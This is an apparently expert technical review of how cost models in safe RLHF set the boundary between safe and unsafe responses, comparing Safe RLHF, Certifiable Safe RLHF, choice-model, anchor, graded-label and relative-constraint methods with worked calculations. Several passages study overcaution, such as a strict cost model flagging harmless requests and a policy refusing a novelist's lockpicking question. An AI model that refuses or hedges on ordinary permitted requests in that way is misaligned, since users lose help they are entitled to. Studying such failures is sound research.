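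Adding the labels also improved accuracy on comparisons, from 69.5% to 74.47%. Some of this gain is unsurprising because, under the ranking rule, a model that recognises unsafe responses can order every pair with one safe and one unsafe response.

### Whether labels alone would be enough

Dai and colleagues tried dropping the comparisons and using an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, and found that it improved harmlessness much less than their combined model did. Like the cost model, the classifier has a natural zero, because its raw output, the logit, is zero at a probability of 50%. In their account, the labels supply this threshold, while the comparisons give the policy a direction in which to improve.

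Ji and colleagues give figures for a related experiment. They replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each harm category, and used either the highest or the average of the 14 probabilities as the cost. GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' responses with those of the original model, Alpaca-7B:

| Cost used in training | Preferred for harmlessness | Preferred for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
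| Comparisons and labels | 82.57% | 85.57% |
| Highest of 14 probabilities | 64.50% | 74.00% |
| Average of 14 probabilities | 59.07% | 69.43% |

When a very harmful response improves from a cost of 6 to a cost of 4, the probability of an unsafe label falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%, so a policy trained on probabilities instead of costs gains little from the improvement. Probabilities also can't be negative, so a limit of 0 would be impossible to meet in practice, and any other limit would have affected the result. I would therefore give more weight to the experiment with logits, which kept the zero point and still did worse. Both experiments suggest that labels alone lose useful information about degrees of harm, though neither shows that every classifier would fail.

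Dropping the labels removes the zero point that updates to the Lagrange multiplier depend on. If the developer therefore stops updating the multiplier, the method reduces to subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, as Dai and colleagues point out.

### What became of the method

The labelling scheme and the released cost models have lasted much longer than the 2023 policies. Those policies were versions of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that was weak even by 2024 standards.

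*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) extended the scheme to 19 harm categories, used people and AI together to annotate the responses, and moved to newer Llama-based models. It also graded unsafe responses as minor, moderate or severe, but its cost model still used only +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, so minor and severe harms affected the zero point in the same way. The grades helped train a separate moderation classifier, which was 93% accurate at telling safe responses from unsafe ones but correctly identified only 47% of minor harms, which would be expected to lie nearest the border.

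BeaverTails-V extends the scheme to prompts with images. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) trains on about 30,000 of its examples, which have separate safety and helpfulness preferences as well as safe-or-unsafe labels across 20 categories. *Safe RLHF* remains a standard baseline, for example in Li and colleagues' language-model experiments.

Researchers now use the released Beaver cost models mostly as automatic judges, and much of this work doesn't need the zero point. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reverses the sign of the unified model's cost and reports the result as a harmlessness score, so a cost of −4.71 becomes a score of 4.71. *SEDATE* (2026), which tests a way of steering models away from harmful output, divides the cost by response length and checks whether the average is lower than the original model's.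 Dividing by length preserves the cost's sign, but a value of −3 no longer corresponds to a 5% chance of an unsafe label. The paper gets its rate of unsafe responses from a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3.

*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) also uses the Beaver models as its main judge and reports that their helpfulness judgments matched people's 81.0% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o's did. This is encouraging for the reward model, but it doesn't test the cost model's zero point.

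Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) rely on the zero point directly in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model with 70 million parameters to keep its average cost, as scored by the unified Beaver cost model, at or below 0. Dai and colleagues had built that cost model to score finished policies and did not use it to train their own. The raters' labels from 2023 determine what the limit of 0 means in this experiment, but the raters judged answers from a model about a hundred times larger.

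## Can the comparisons pull the zero point out of place?

Safety labels can set the zero point only if they carry enough weight in training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the comparisons outweigh the labels in Safe RLHF's cost model, so safe responses can end up with positive costs. This error would make the safety constraint too strict.

### The five-response example

K responses to a prompt form K(K−1)/2 pairs but receive only K labels, so the comparisons increasingly outnumber the labels as K grows.

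The New Jersey group illustrates the danger with two responses that both carry a safe label. The first is very safe, and the example holds its cost, C₁, at −0.9. Raters always rank the second as more harmful, and training is free to move its cost, C₂. With N comparisons and K labels, the part of the loss that depends on C₂ is

L(C₂) = −N log σ(C₂ − C₁) − K log σ(−C₂)

This is lowest where the upward push from the comparisons equals the downward push from the labels:

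N σ(C₁ − C₂) = K σ(C₂)

With five responses, N is 10 and K is 5, and the solution is C₂ ≈ 0.12. The cost model would then predict a 53% chance of an unsafe label for a response that raters labelled safe.

The arithmetic is correct, but the loss that Dai and colleagues print for Safe RLHF counts the labels differently. It averages over pairs, and every pair brings the labels of both its responses with it. If a prompt has five responses, each response appears in four pairs, so its label counts four times. In the example, each of the N comparisons would therefore come with its own label term for the second response, and the balance becomes

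σ(C₁ − C₂) = σ(C₂)

which gives C₂ = C₁/2 = −0.45. Neither paper does this calculation. N has dropped out, so the number of responses no longer matters:

| Responses | Comparisons | Labels | C₂ in the example | C₂ under the printed Safe RLHF loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | −0.12 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.12 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 | 0.31 | −0.45 |

The last column holds only if the Safe RLHF code follows the equation printed in the paper. The objection is also stronger against the earlier *BeaverTails* loss, which gives the labels half as much weight. For a response that raters rank as more harmful in every pair, that loss gives C₂ ≈ 0.12 regardless of the number of responses.

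### What happens when both costs can move

Even the *BeaverTails* result depends on holding C₁ at −0.9. In real training C₁ moves too, and both its label and its comparisons push it down. Suppose C₁ = −2t and C₂ = −t. For any positive t, the signs and the order are both correct. The Safe RLHF loss for this pair is 0.75 at t = 1 and 0.01 at t = 5. It approaches zero as t grows, whatever weight the labels have, because each term approaches zero separately.

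The same construction works for any number of responses, provided raters never rank a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one, as the labelling instructions require. A model that could set every cost freely and trained for long enough would therefore fit all the rankings and labels.

The small penalty on the squared costs, which Dai and colleagues set to 0.01 in their later rounds, is one of the things that stop costs from growing without limit. For this pair, it would stop the costs at about −5.4 and −2.5, and both responses would still count as safe. Under the printed loss, no penalty of this kind, however strong, can make a safe response's cost positive. Suppose the safe response with the highest cost had a cost above zero. Any response that raters rank as less harmful than this one is also safe, so its cost is no higher, and the comparison pushes the highest cost up with a force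 of at most ½. The label in the same pair pushes that cost down with a force of more than ½, so training lowers it. With the labels at half weight, a penalty could push C₂ above zero, but for this pair it would have to be about 0.34, 34 times the value Dai and colleagues used.

The remaining causes are more ordinary, but they could also displace the zero point, at least for some prompts. A network can't set each cost independently, because it scores all responses with the same parameters, and responses with similar wording tend to get similar costs. Training may also stop before the costs have spread out (Dai and colleagues went through the data twice). Raters also make mistakes. Suppose they label a response safe but rank it as more harmful than an unsafe response with a cost of 2. If the safe response's cost is C, the label and the comparison balance when σ(2 − C) = σ(C), which gives it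 a cost of 1. Better data or a better network would help with these problems, but having fewer responses per prompt would not help much.

A second calculation in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* puts the safe response where the formula requires the more harmful one. The safe response has a cost of −0.92 and the unsafe one a cost of 2.61, so both are on the correct side of zero. Because of the swap, the paper reports a loss of 12.2 and concludes that training could drive the model away from the right answer. With the responses in the correct positions, the loss is only 0.44.

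### A cost model without comparisons

To fix this, the New Jersey group drops the comparisons. Its cost model is a classifier, fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter chat model Llama 2, that gives the probability that a response is unsafe. A score of 0.5 divides safe from unsafe. Dai and colleagues had also tried a classifier and found that it improved harmlessness less than their combined model did, so the two groups disagree about whether comparisons help.

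The training data also differ. The group collected about 3,680 prompt-response pairs, used 2,500 for training and kept the rest for tests. A human expert wrote and labelled about 2,280 of the pairs, and others came from existing language models or the Safe RLHF data. Many pairs have harmless responses that contain alarming words, such as an educational answer about ethical hacking. Any response with information that could help someone do harm counts as unsafe, whatever reason the user gives for asking. The classifier was 98% accurate on a held-out set of only 48 examples.

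The group also changed how the policy trains. It replaced the adjustable Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit:

maximise E[R] − λ · max(0, E[C] − b)

For rewards between 0 and R_max, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε. This bound is the "certifiable" part of the method. It applies to the learned cost, so it is only as reliable as the classifier's dividing line.

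The paper's list of settings gives the threshold as −0.4 and −0.5. If these were values of b itself, no policy could meet the limit, because a probability can't be negative, and the penalty would never switch off. The sign probably follows Dai and colleagues, who write the limit as −d, so the real limits were probably 0.4 and 0.5.

### How the two cost models compare

The group had each policy answer 1,000 prompts from its own test data, scored the responses with both cost models, and asked human experts to check the responses that each model marked safe:

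| Responses from | Cost model | Marked safe | Experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF policy | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF policy | New classifier | 786 | 714 |
| New policy | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
| New policy | New classifier | 898 | 842 |

When the older model marked a response safe, it was right about as often as the classifier (91.5% against 90.8% on the Safe RLHF policy's responses). But it missed at least 628 of that policy's safe responses. It was also strict in one of the paper's printed examples, in which a novelist wanted a character to pick a lock realistically. The new policy replied that this was impossible without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith, and the older model gave the reply a score of 0.80.

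XSTest, an outside benchmark, is meant to catch this kind of overreaction. It has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing time at an airport, and 200 harmful ones. Each cost model's score was 0.7 times its success rate on the harmless prompts plus 0.3 times its rate on the harmful ones. On the Safe RLHF policy's responses, the older model scored 0.07 and the classifier 0.91.

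The scoring here is odd. The older model flagged almost everything, yet it got credit for only 14 of the 200 harmful prompts. Most likely, a success on a harmful prompt meant marking the policy's response as a safe refusal. If so, a cost model that marked every response safe would score a perfect 1. This scoring would also explain how the classifier beat the human experts, whose verdicts scored 0.89. The XSTest result therefore confirms that the older model, as the group used it, was very strict, but it is poor evidence that the classifier can recognise harm.

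### Which cut-off did the older model have?

Safe RLHF's raw costs have no upper or lower bound. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, the public page for a cost model that the Peking University team released, shows a harmless greeting with a cost of −10.75. But every score that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports for this older model is between 0.586 and 0.985. The raw costs must have been converted, but the paper gives neither the conversion nor the cut-off.

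The natural conversion is the logistic function, which turns a cost of 0 into 0.5. If the group used it, all the printed examples have positive raw costs, and even a list of ways to pass the time at an airport has a raw cost of about 0.35. The zero point would then be in the wrong place for these responses. But if the group rescaled the costs in some other way, for example by stretching the observed range to fit between 0 and 1, a cut-off at 0.5 would be arbitrary.

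In a further test, the group used 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, 466 labelled safe and 534 labelled unsafe. The older model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the safe ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. Dai and colleagues report accuracies of 84.5% to 95.6% for their cost models on held-out labels of the same kind. They also found that their unified model placed the original Alpaca-7B's responses almost evenly on either side of zero. A well-placed zero point would produce about that split, because raters labelled 53% of Alpaca-7B's responses unsafe.

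These results are hard to reconcile unless the two groups scored the responses differently. A cut-off that was much too low would explain why every unsafe response was caught but nine in ten safe ones were also flagged. A difference in text format could also be responsible, because the released model is designed for a fixed conversation layout around the prompt and response.

A bad cut-off can't explain every error, though. The highest printed score, 0.985, is for a plain refusal to suggest a good place for a murder. A response the group labelled unsafe, about smuggling information past surveillance in a dystopian story, scored 0.839. No single cut-off could classify both correctly. The group chose its examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is, but they suggest that the older model reacts to alarming words in the prompt or the response.

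### Wording, training data or the loss?

Sensitivity to alarming words does not necessarily come from the ranking loss. A classifier trained only on labels can also learn it if such words appear mostly in unsafe training examples. The New Jersey group's training set contains many harmless responses with alarming words, which may be enough to remove this sensitivity.

The test on Safe RLHF's own data helps separate these explanations, because for that test the group trained its classifier on the Safe RLHF training data. The classifier was still right 97.0% of the time, so the curated data can't be the whole reason for its success. But it also started from a chat model that Meta had already trained to be safe, whereas the older cost model started from the original LLaMA, which had no such training. The paper doesn't include an experiment that isolates the effect of the comparisons, which would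 mean training the same network on the same data with and without the ranking loss, then comparing the costs of the responses labeled safe.

It does have a two-by-two experiment on the trained policies, which combines each cost model with each way of enforcing the limit. Human evaluators judged the responses to the group's own prompts and to JailbreakBench, an outside set of 200 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers:

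| Cost model | Enforcement | Safe, own prompts | Safe and helpful, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable λ | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| New classifier | Adjustable λ | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

On the group's own prompts, the new cost model alone raises the share of safe responses by 11.3 percentage points, the fixed penalty alone raises it by 6.3, and the two together raise it by 29.6. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, produced the same ordering on JailbreakBench. These results are good evidence that the complete method gives safer policies at this scale, but much weaker evidence about the comparisons, because replacing the cost model changes the network, the data, the loss and the numerical scale at once.

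The first row of the table also fits poorly with a zero point that is far too strict. If the Safe RLHF cost model scored nearly every safe response as a violation, λ would keep rising and the policy should become too cautious. But more than a third of that policy's responses were unsafe, and evaluators found over 90% of its safe responses helpful. The errors may differ from prompt to prompt, in which case moving the zero point by a constant would not fix them. Costs may be too high for harmless questions that sound alarming and too low for harmful requests in innocent language.

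### Changing the mix of labels

A developer can move the zero point while leaving the comparisons unchanged, by changing the proportion of unsafe examples in the training data. Developers often do this when unsafe responses are rare, because a model could otherwise score well by labeling everything safe. For example, they might resample data in which 5% of the responses are unsafe until the safe and unsafe labels are equally common.

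Bayes' rule shows what this does to a classifier. For a response y,

log [P(unsafe | y) / P(safe | y)] = log [P(y | unsafe) / P(y | safe)] + log [P(unsafe) / P(safe)]

The left side is the log-odds that the response is unsafe. Resampling leaves the first term on the right unchanged, because unsafe responses still look the way they did before, and so do safe ones. The second term rises from ln(5/95), which is −2.94, to ln(50/50), which is 0. The log-odds of every response therefore rise by ln 19, or about 2.94. The sign loss treats the cost as exactly these log-odds, so in a well-fitted model all the costs rise by the same amount:

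| Chance of an unsafe label in the original data | Cost before resampling | Cost after resampling | Modelled chance after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −1.65 | 16% |
| 5% | −2.94 | 0 | 50% |
| 20% | −1.39 | 1.56 | 83% |
| 50% | 0 | 2.94 | 95% |

After resampling, the zero point lies at responses that raters would label unsafe only one time in 20, and the average cost rises by 2.94. Clear cases keep the correct sign (the greeting's cost would go from −10.75 to about −7.8), but borderline responses switch from safe to unsafe. With the stated limit unchanged, this would tighten a constraint almost as much as Dai and colleagues did when they lowered the limit from 0 to −3.

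The comparisons can't prevent this shift, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking loss. The problem also extends beyond binary labels. If raters could reject every response offered, resampling by whether they did so would cause a similar shift.

The effect arises when developers select examples by their labels. Adding more prompts of a certain kind, such as attempts to trick the model, also changes the proportion of unsafe responses. But it doesn't change the chance that raters would label a particular response unsafe, so a flexible enough model would keep its zero point.

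This distinction matters for the unified Beaver cost model, which Liu and colleagues later used with a limit of 0. Dai and colleagues trained it on "evenly balanced" data from their three rounds. That phrase could mean equal numbers from each round or equal numbers of safe and unsafe labels. About 11% of the labels in the third round were unsafe, and balancing such data by label would raise the costs by ln(89/11), or about 2.1.

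A developer who knows both proportions can undo the shift by subtracting the constant from every cost or adding it to the limit. That is harder with a hand-built data set such as the New Jersey group's. People wrote most of the examples specifically for the data set, so there is no original rate to restore, and the classifier's 0.5 line depends partly on how many unsafe examples they chose to include.

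## What other ways are there to fix a threshold, or to do without one?

Labeling every response safe or unsafe is one way to tie costs to a standard of acceptability. Raters can also reject all the responses they are shown, compare responses with items whose acceptability is already agreed, or grade how harmful each response is. Some methods keep the safe and unsafe classes but drop the ranking. Others use no absolute threshold and only require the trained policy to be safer than the reference policy.

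| What raters do | What their answers fix | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best response or reject them all | A zero point for each prompt | No ranking among rejected responses |
| Compare responses with anchor items | The distance from each anchor | Somebody has to agree on the anchors |
| Grade unsafe responses by severity | Several possible cut-offs | Grades are harder to predict than a yes-or-no label |
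| Label stretches of behaviour, without ranking | A count of unsafe steps | No degrees of harm |
| Only compare | The improvement over the reference policy | The result may still be unsafe |

### Letting raters reject everything

Rho and Lee borrow their method from the economics of consumer choice, where a shopper can always take the "outside option" of buying nothing. In their version for language models, a rater sees J responses to a prompt and either picks the best or rejects them all.

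Give each response i a score S_i, where higher is better, and give rejection a score S₀. The rater's impression of each option is its score plus some random noise, and the rater picks the option with the highest total. If the noise is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution (the standard assumption in this field), then

P(pick i) = exp(S_i) / [exp(S₀) + exp(S₁) + … + exp(S_J)]

Now write R_i for S_i − S₀ and divide the top and bottom by exp(S₀):

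P(pick i) = exp(R_i) / [1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J)]

P(reject all) = 1 / [1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J)]

Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm gives

R_i = log [P(pick i) / P(reject all)]

A response's score is therefore the log-odds of picking it versus rejecting everything. For example, if two responses have scores of 1 and −1, raters should pick the first 67% of the time, pick the second 9% of the time and reject both 24% of the time. Adding a constant to both scores would change these predictions, because the 1 in the denominator stays the same. With only one response, the formula reduces to σ(R), which is the sign loss from *Safe RLHF* with the sign reversed.

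The rejection score S₀ can differ from prompt to prompt. Rho and Lee expect raters to demand more of an answer to a factual question than of a piece of creative writing. Their model learns only R and never estimates S₀ separately, so an R of 0 means "just acceptable for this prompt".

One choice takes less effort than two labels and a comparison, but it provides less information. A rater who picks A over B shows that A is acceptable, but not whether B is. A rater who rejects both doesn't show which is worse, and a policy that gives only unacceptable answers to a prompt needs that information to improve.

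The independence assumption can also move the zero point. Suppose raters would reject a response half the time if they saw it alone, so its score should be 0. If they see it next to a near-copy, they will probably still reject both half the time and otherwise pick one at random, so each is picked 25% of the time. The formula then gives each response a score of log(0.25/0.5), or −0.69. Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation, but a model's responses to the same prompt are often very similar.

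### How well the outside option worked

Rho and Lee tested the method on a very small scale, training a language model with 270 million parameters to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a simulated rater instead of humans. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and the simulated rater added Gumbel noise to the scores and chose among two continuations and an outside option fixed at 0. The rater therefore satisfied the choice model's assumptions exactly and applied the same standard to every prompt.

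The learned scores served to decide when a continuation was good enough to show. The usual procedure took the best of 32 continuations. The new one generated 16, stopped if the best was good enough, and otherwise generated 16 more:

| Procedure | Cut-off | Unacceptable but accepted | Acceptable but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 0 | 210 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16 | 0 | 225 | 73 |
| Two batches of 16 | 0.60, then 0.75 | 63 | 548 |

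The main result is a 70% fall in false acceptances, from 210 to 63, which came from raising the cut-off. This also lowered the acceptance rate for acceptable continuations from 95.4% to 65.7%. With the cut-off at the learned zero point, the new and old procedures both accepted about 54% of the unacceptable continuations. The highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate, so Rho and Lee used continuations of difficult prompts to calculate how far the cut-off had to rise as the number of candidates grew. A zero point that is right on average can thus be too lenient for a response selected for its high score, and reinforcement learning also selects for good scores.

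Some large data sets include an outside option. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) let raters of paired responses answer "Neither response is valid", but excluded those answers from the data, so its reward models learned nothing from them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has the same option but reserves it for egregious problems. If both responses do what the prompt asked without a critical error, raters have to choose one. A zero point learned from these rejections would separate useless responses from the rest, which is a much lower standard than "good enough". Both data sets also concern general quality more than harm.

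### Comparing responses with anchor items

An anchor is an item whose standing people already agree on. When raters compare new items with it, their comparisons fix the whole scale relative to that agreed standing. Zhao and colleagues used paintings with undisputed ratings as anchors.

Franceschini and Maisano (2018), in *A novel technique based on the Law of Comparative Judgment*, use two anchors and Thurstone's scaling method. Judges rank ordinary objects together with two imaginary ones. Z has none of the quality in question, and M has as much of it as anyone can imagine. If x is an object's value on Thurstone's arbitrary scale, its new value is

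y = 100 · (x − x_Z) / (x_M − x_Z)

Adding a constant to every x changes nothing, because the constant cancels in both differences, and multiplying every x by the same number has no effect either. Two anchors therefore fix the unit as well as the zero, so a second group of judges that is half as noisy no longer produces a scale twice as wide.

In their example, five judges ranked four products by ease of use. The products had arbitrary values of −0.46, −0.87, 0.83 and 0.70, with Z at −1.54 and M at 1.35. On the new scale they scored 37.5, 23.2, 81.9 and 77.4.

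However, judges nearly always agree about extreme anchors, and a unanimous verdict shows the order of two items but not the size of the gap between them. Six of the nine comparisons that involved an anchor were unanimous. Thurstone's formula would make these gaps infinite, so Franceschini and Maisano capped them at about 2, a number that didn't come from the judges. The choice of cap has a modest effect here. A cap of 3 would raise the best product's score from 82 to 87 and lower the worst product's from 23 to 21.

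Neither anchor would mark the threshold for a safety constraint anyway, since the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls somewhere between them. A developer would need an anchor on the line itself, such as an answer that a review panel has judged only just acceptable. Comparisons would then determine C(y) − C(anchor), and the developer could set the anchor's cost to 0. Such an anchor resembles the virtual response in *Safe RLHF*, except that raters can read it.

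An anchor near the line also gives more precise results. When 100 raters compare the anchor with a response, the standard error of the gap in cost is 0.2 if they split evenly and about 0.7 if they split 98 to 2. Precision matters because an error in the anchor's position moves every cost by the same amount.

It is hard to choose how many anchors to use. If each prompt has its own, somebody has to write and approve thousands of borderline answers. If all prompts share one, raters have to compare unrelated answers, such as deciding whether a pancake recipe without an allergy warning is worse than a borderline answer about locks.

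### Grading the harm

A yes-or-no label gives one cut-off, and graded labels give several. Ji and colleagues based the three grades of harm in *PKU-SafeRLHF* on film ratings, US emergency management and Anthropic's safety policy, among other sources:

| Grade | Typical harm | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Brief, small effects on individuals | No outside help |
| Moderate | Usually illegal, with serious harm to individuals or limited harm to groups | Professionals or the government |
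| Severe | Widespread, lasting harm, often to groups | National or international resources |

Together with "safe", these grades create three borders. Statisticians have a standard way of placing such borders on one scale:

P(grade k or worse) = σ(C − t_k)

Here t₁ is the border between safe and minor, t₂ between minor and moderate, and t₃ between moderate and severe. Setting t₁ to 0 gives the usual zero point, and the other two would be learned in training. If t₂ were 2 and t₃ were 4, a response with a cost of 3 would have a 95% chance of being graded unsafe, a 73% chance of moderate or worse, and a 27% chance of severe.

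A developer could then choose a cut-off to suit the product. A tool for novelists might use t₂. This would allow insults, which would usually count as minor, but rule out burglary instructions, which would probably count as moderate because they help with a crime. The developer could change the cut-off later without collecting new labels.

Ji and colleagues did not build such a model, and their moderation classifier's results suggest that the extra borders are harder to learn. It was less accurate on the grades (85%) than on safe versus unsafe, and it recognised only 64% of the severe cases. The definitions also combine the size of a harm, its legality and the resources needed for recovery. Putting these on a single cost scale assumes that they rise together, which may not always be true.

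### Labels without a ranking

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses labels alone for simulated robots and self-driving cars. In its method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), an evaluator first sees a whole trajectory and then labels it in segments, marking a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment. Chirra and colleagues chose this strict rule because they expected people to apply it more consistently than a vaguer one.

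Each step has a true cost of either 0 or 1, and the method has to work out which steps made a segment unsafe. If p is the probability that a step is safe, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of all its p's. In long segments this product almost vanishes. A hundred steps that are each 95% likely to be safe give 0.6%, and training on such small numbers is unstable. RLSF therefore copies each segment's label to all its steps and trains an ordinary classifier on them. With enough data, the classifier's output for a step approaches

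p = (appearances in safe segments) / (all appearances)

A step costs 1 if p is below ½.

This rule can mistake a safe step for an unsafe one, but not the reverse. An unsafe step makes its whole segment unsafe, so its p is 0 and the rule always labels it unsafe. A safe step can also be labeled unsafe if it often appears in the same segments as unsafe steps. If a robot passes through a doorway in ten segments and hits something later in six of them, the doorway has a p of 0.4 and counts as unsafe. The learned cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, and a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true one. This guarantee assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes and that the data cover every situation. A neural network trained on a limited sample can only approximate these conditions.

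Shorter segments reduce false alarms but require more labels. A 1,000-step trajectory needs 10 labels with segments of 100 steps and 100 labels with segments of 10. To limit the number of labels, RLSF collects them only for trajectories that contain enough unfamiliar situations.

In return, the evaluator gets a cost with a clear meaning, the number of unsafe steps (with later steps counting for less). But RLSF takes the cost limit as given, and it treats all unsafe steps alike, so brushing against a box counts as much as hitting a person.

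*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) does without a cost model. It takes a policy that already performs well and trains it on 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories. The loss is adapted from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy straight from comparisons without a separate reward model. At each step of a safe trajectory, the loss favours the recorded action over one that the current policy proposes in the same situation. For unsafe trajectories, it reverses this preference. Another term trains the policy to imitate the safe trajectories so that it can still do its task.

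The method turns two sorted sets into comparisons. Many of these comparisons are wrong, because a proposed action can be safer than a recorded safe one. In two simulated running tasks, the share of pairs with contradictory safety labels fell during training from about 70% to 62% on one and from about 54% to 38% on the other.

On 12 simulated tasks, the original policies incurred 1.9 to 9.8 times the permitted cost. After training, 11 of the 12 met the limit, but most ended far below it, at 3% to 42% of the permitted cost. One walking robot used only 3%, while its reward fell from 0.93 to 0.75. The method has no Lagrange multiplier to steer the policy towards the limit, so the developer can't easily trade unused cost for reward.

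PREFINE doesn't find a threshold either. Verma and colleagues sorted the trajectories by their known numerical costs, using cut-offs of 30, 40 and 50. Without such costs, people would have to sort them, and their judgments would amount to safety labels.

### Comparing the policy with its starting point

Instead of limiting the average cost itself, a developer can require it to fall by a margin m from that of the reference policy:

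E_π[C] ≤ E_ref[C] − m

If we add a constant c to every cost, both sides rise by c and the constraint stays the same. A different constant for each prompt also cancels, because both policies answer the same prompts:

E_π[C + c(x)] − E_ref[C + c(x)] = E_π[C] − E_ref[C]

Comparisons determine the gaps between costs under the Bradley-Terry model, so they are enough for this constraint. In the locked-door example, suppose the reference policy refuses, answers carefully and gives the full harmful instructions equally often. Its average cost is −0.33 with the original costs. The best policies are then:

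| Required fall in average cost | Highest-reward policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | Careful answer 78% of the time, harmful answer 22% |
| 0.67 | Always the careful answer |
| 1 | Careful answer 2/3 of the time, refusal 1/3 |
| 2 | No policy meets the requirement |

All five cost models from the earlier table, which disagreed completely under a fixed limit of 0, give these same answers.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) build two training methods on this constraint in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. They point out that shifts that depend on the prompt don't affect a margin, and that an absolute threshold is intractable with comparisons alone.

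Huang and colleagues also avoid repeatedly adjusting λ during training. They find the right λ first and then train the language model once. They can do this because, for any fixed λ, the earlier formula for the best policy applies with R − λC in place of R, so samples from the reference policy are enough to estimate the average cost each λ would produce.

One version, MoCAN, scores the samples with existing reward and cost models. The other, PECAN, needs only comparisons. It uses DPO to train one policy on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons. If the second policy, π_s, is trained perfectly, rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

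−C(x, y) = β · log [π_s(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The last term is unknown, but it cancels in the margin because it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The safety-trained policy implicitly contains the cost model.

Huang and colleagues tested both versions on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. For MoCAN they tried eight margins, from −1.4 (which lets safety get slightly worse) to 5.4. The trained models came close to the predicted improvements, as scored by a released Beaver cost model. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN when GPT-4 judged the responses, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to imperfect safety- and helpfulness-trained policies. PECAN relies only on comparisons and has no cost model to measure margins with, so they did not check whether it achieved them. The evidence that PECAN achieves its margins is therefore weaker than the evidence for MoCAN.

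Using an absolute limit in the calculation makes the zero point of the cost scale matter again. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, where they find λ in nearly the same way in order to steer a language model without retraining it. Their limit, b, adds a term λb to the formula. If every cost rises by c, this term stays the same while the rest of the formula changes, so the calculation produces a different λ.

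### Comparing whole distributions

Average cost can fall while some responses get worse, so *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares all the costs of the trained policy with those of the reference policy, using a method called RAD. The ideal is *first-order stochastic dominance*, which means that for every cost level, the trained policy exceeds that level no more often than the reference policy does. Equivalently, if we sort each policy's costs from lowest to highest, the trained policy's cost is no higher than the reference policy's at any position.

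Adding one constant to every cost moves both lists equally and doesn't affect dominance. Separate constants for each prompt can affect it, because RAD pools the costs from all prompts before sorting them. Take the locked-door and pancake prompts again, each from half of all users. The reference policy gives burglary instructions and a recipe with an allergy warning. The trained policy gives the careful answer about the door but leaves out the warning. We can subtract 1 from every door cost and add 1 to every recipe cost without changing any comparison within a prompt:

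| Costs | Reference policy, sorted | Trained policy, sorted | Is the trained policy at least as safe throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3, 2 | −2, −1 | No, because −2 is higher than −3 |
| Shifted | −2, 1 | −2, −1 | Yes |

The average falls by 1 in both rows, so a margin constraint would treat them alike. Dominance requires costs that are comparable across prompts, and comparisons within prompts don't provide such costs.

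RAD's training constraint is also weaker than dominance. It adds up the gaps at the positions where the trained policy is safer, ignores those where it is more harmful, and requires the total to reach a margin κ. With κ = 10, a policy could pass if it lowered the cost of the safer half of its responses by 20 and raised the cost of the more harmful half by 5. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint doesn't certify dominance, but write that the ignored part typically shrinks towards zero during training.

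The paper tested RAD on a 3-billion-parameter model with κ = 10. The reference policy's average cost was about 0, so Safe RLHF got a limit of −10 to match. According to the cost model, 55% of the reference policy's responses were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 88–97% for the versions of RAD. These percentages depend on the zero point that a relative constraint is meant to avoid, and the paper describes training the cost model with the ranking loss alone. If it used no other loss, "safe" has no fixed meaning here. A more informative outside test used HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini judged the RAD versions less harmful than the reference policy in 67–77% of cases. Against Safe RLHF, the basic version of RAD was about even, with 38% wins and 40% losses.

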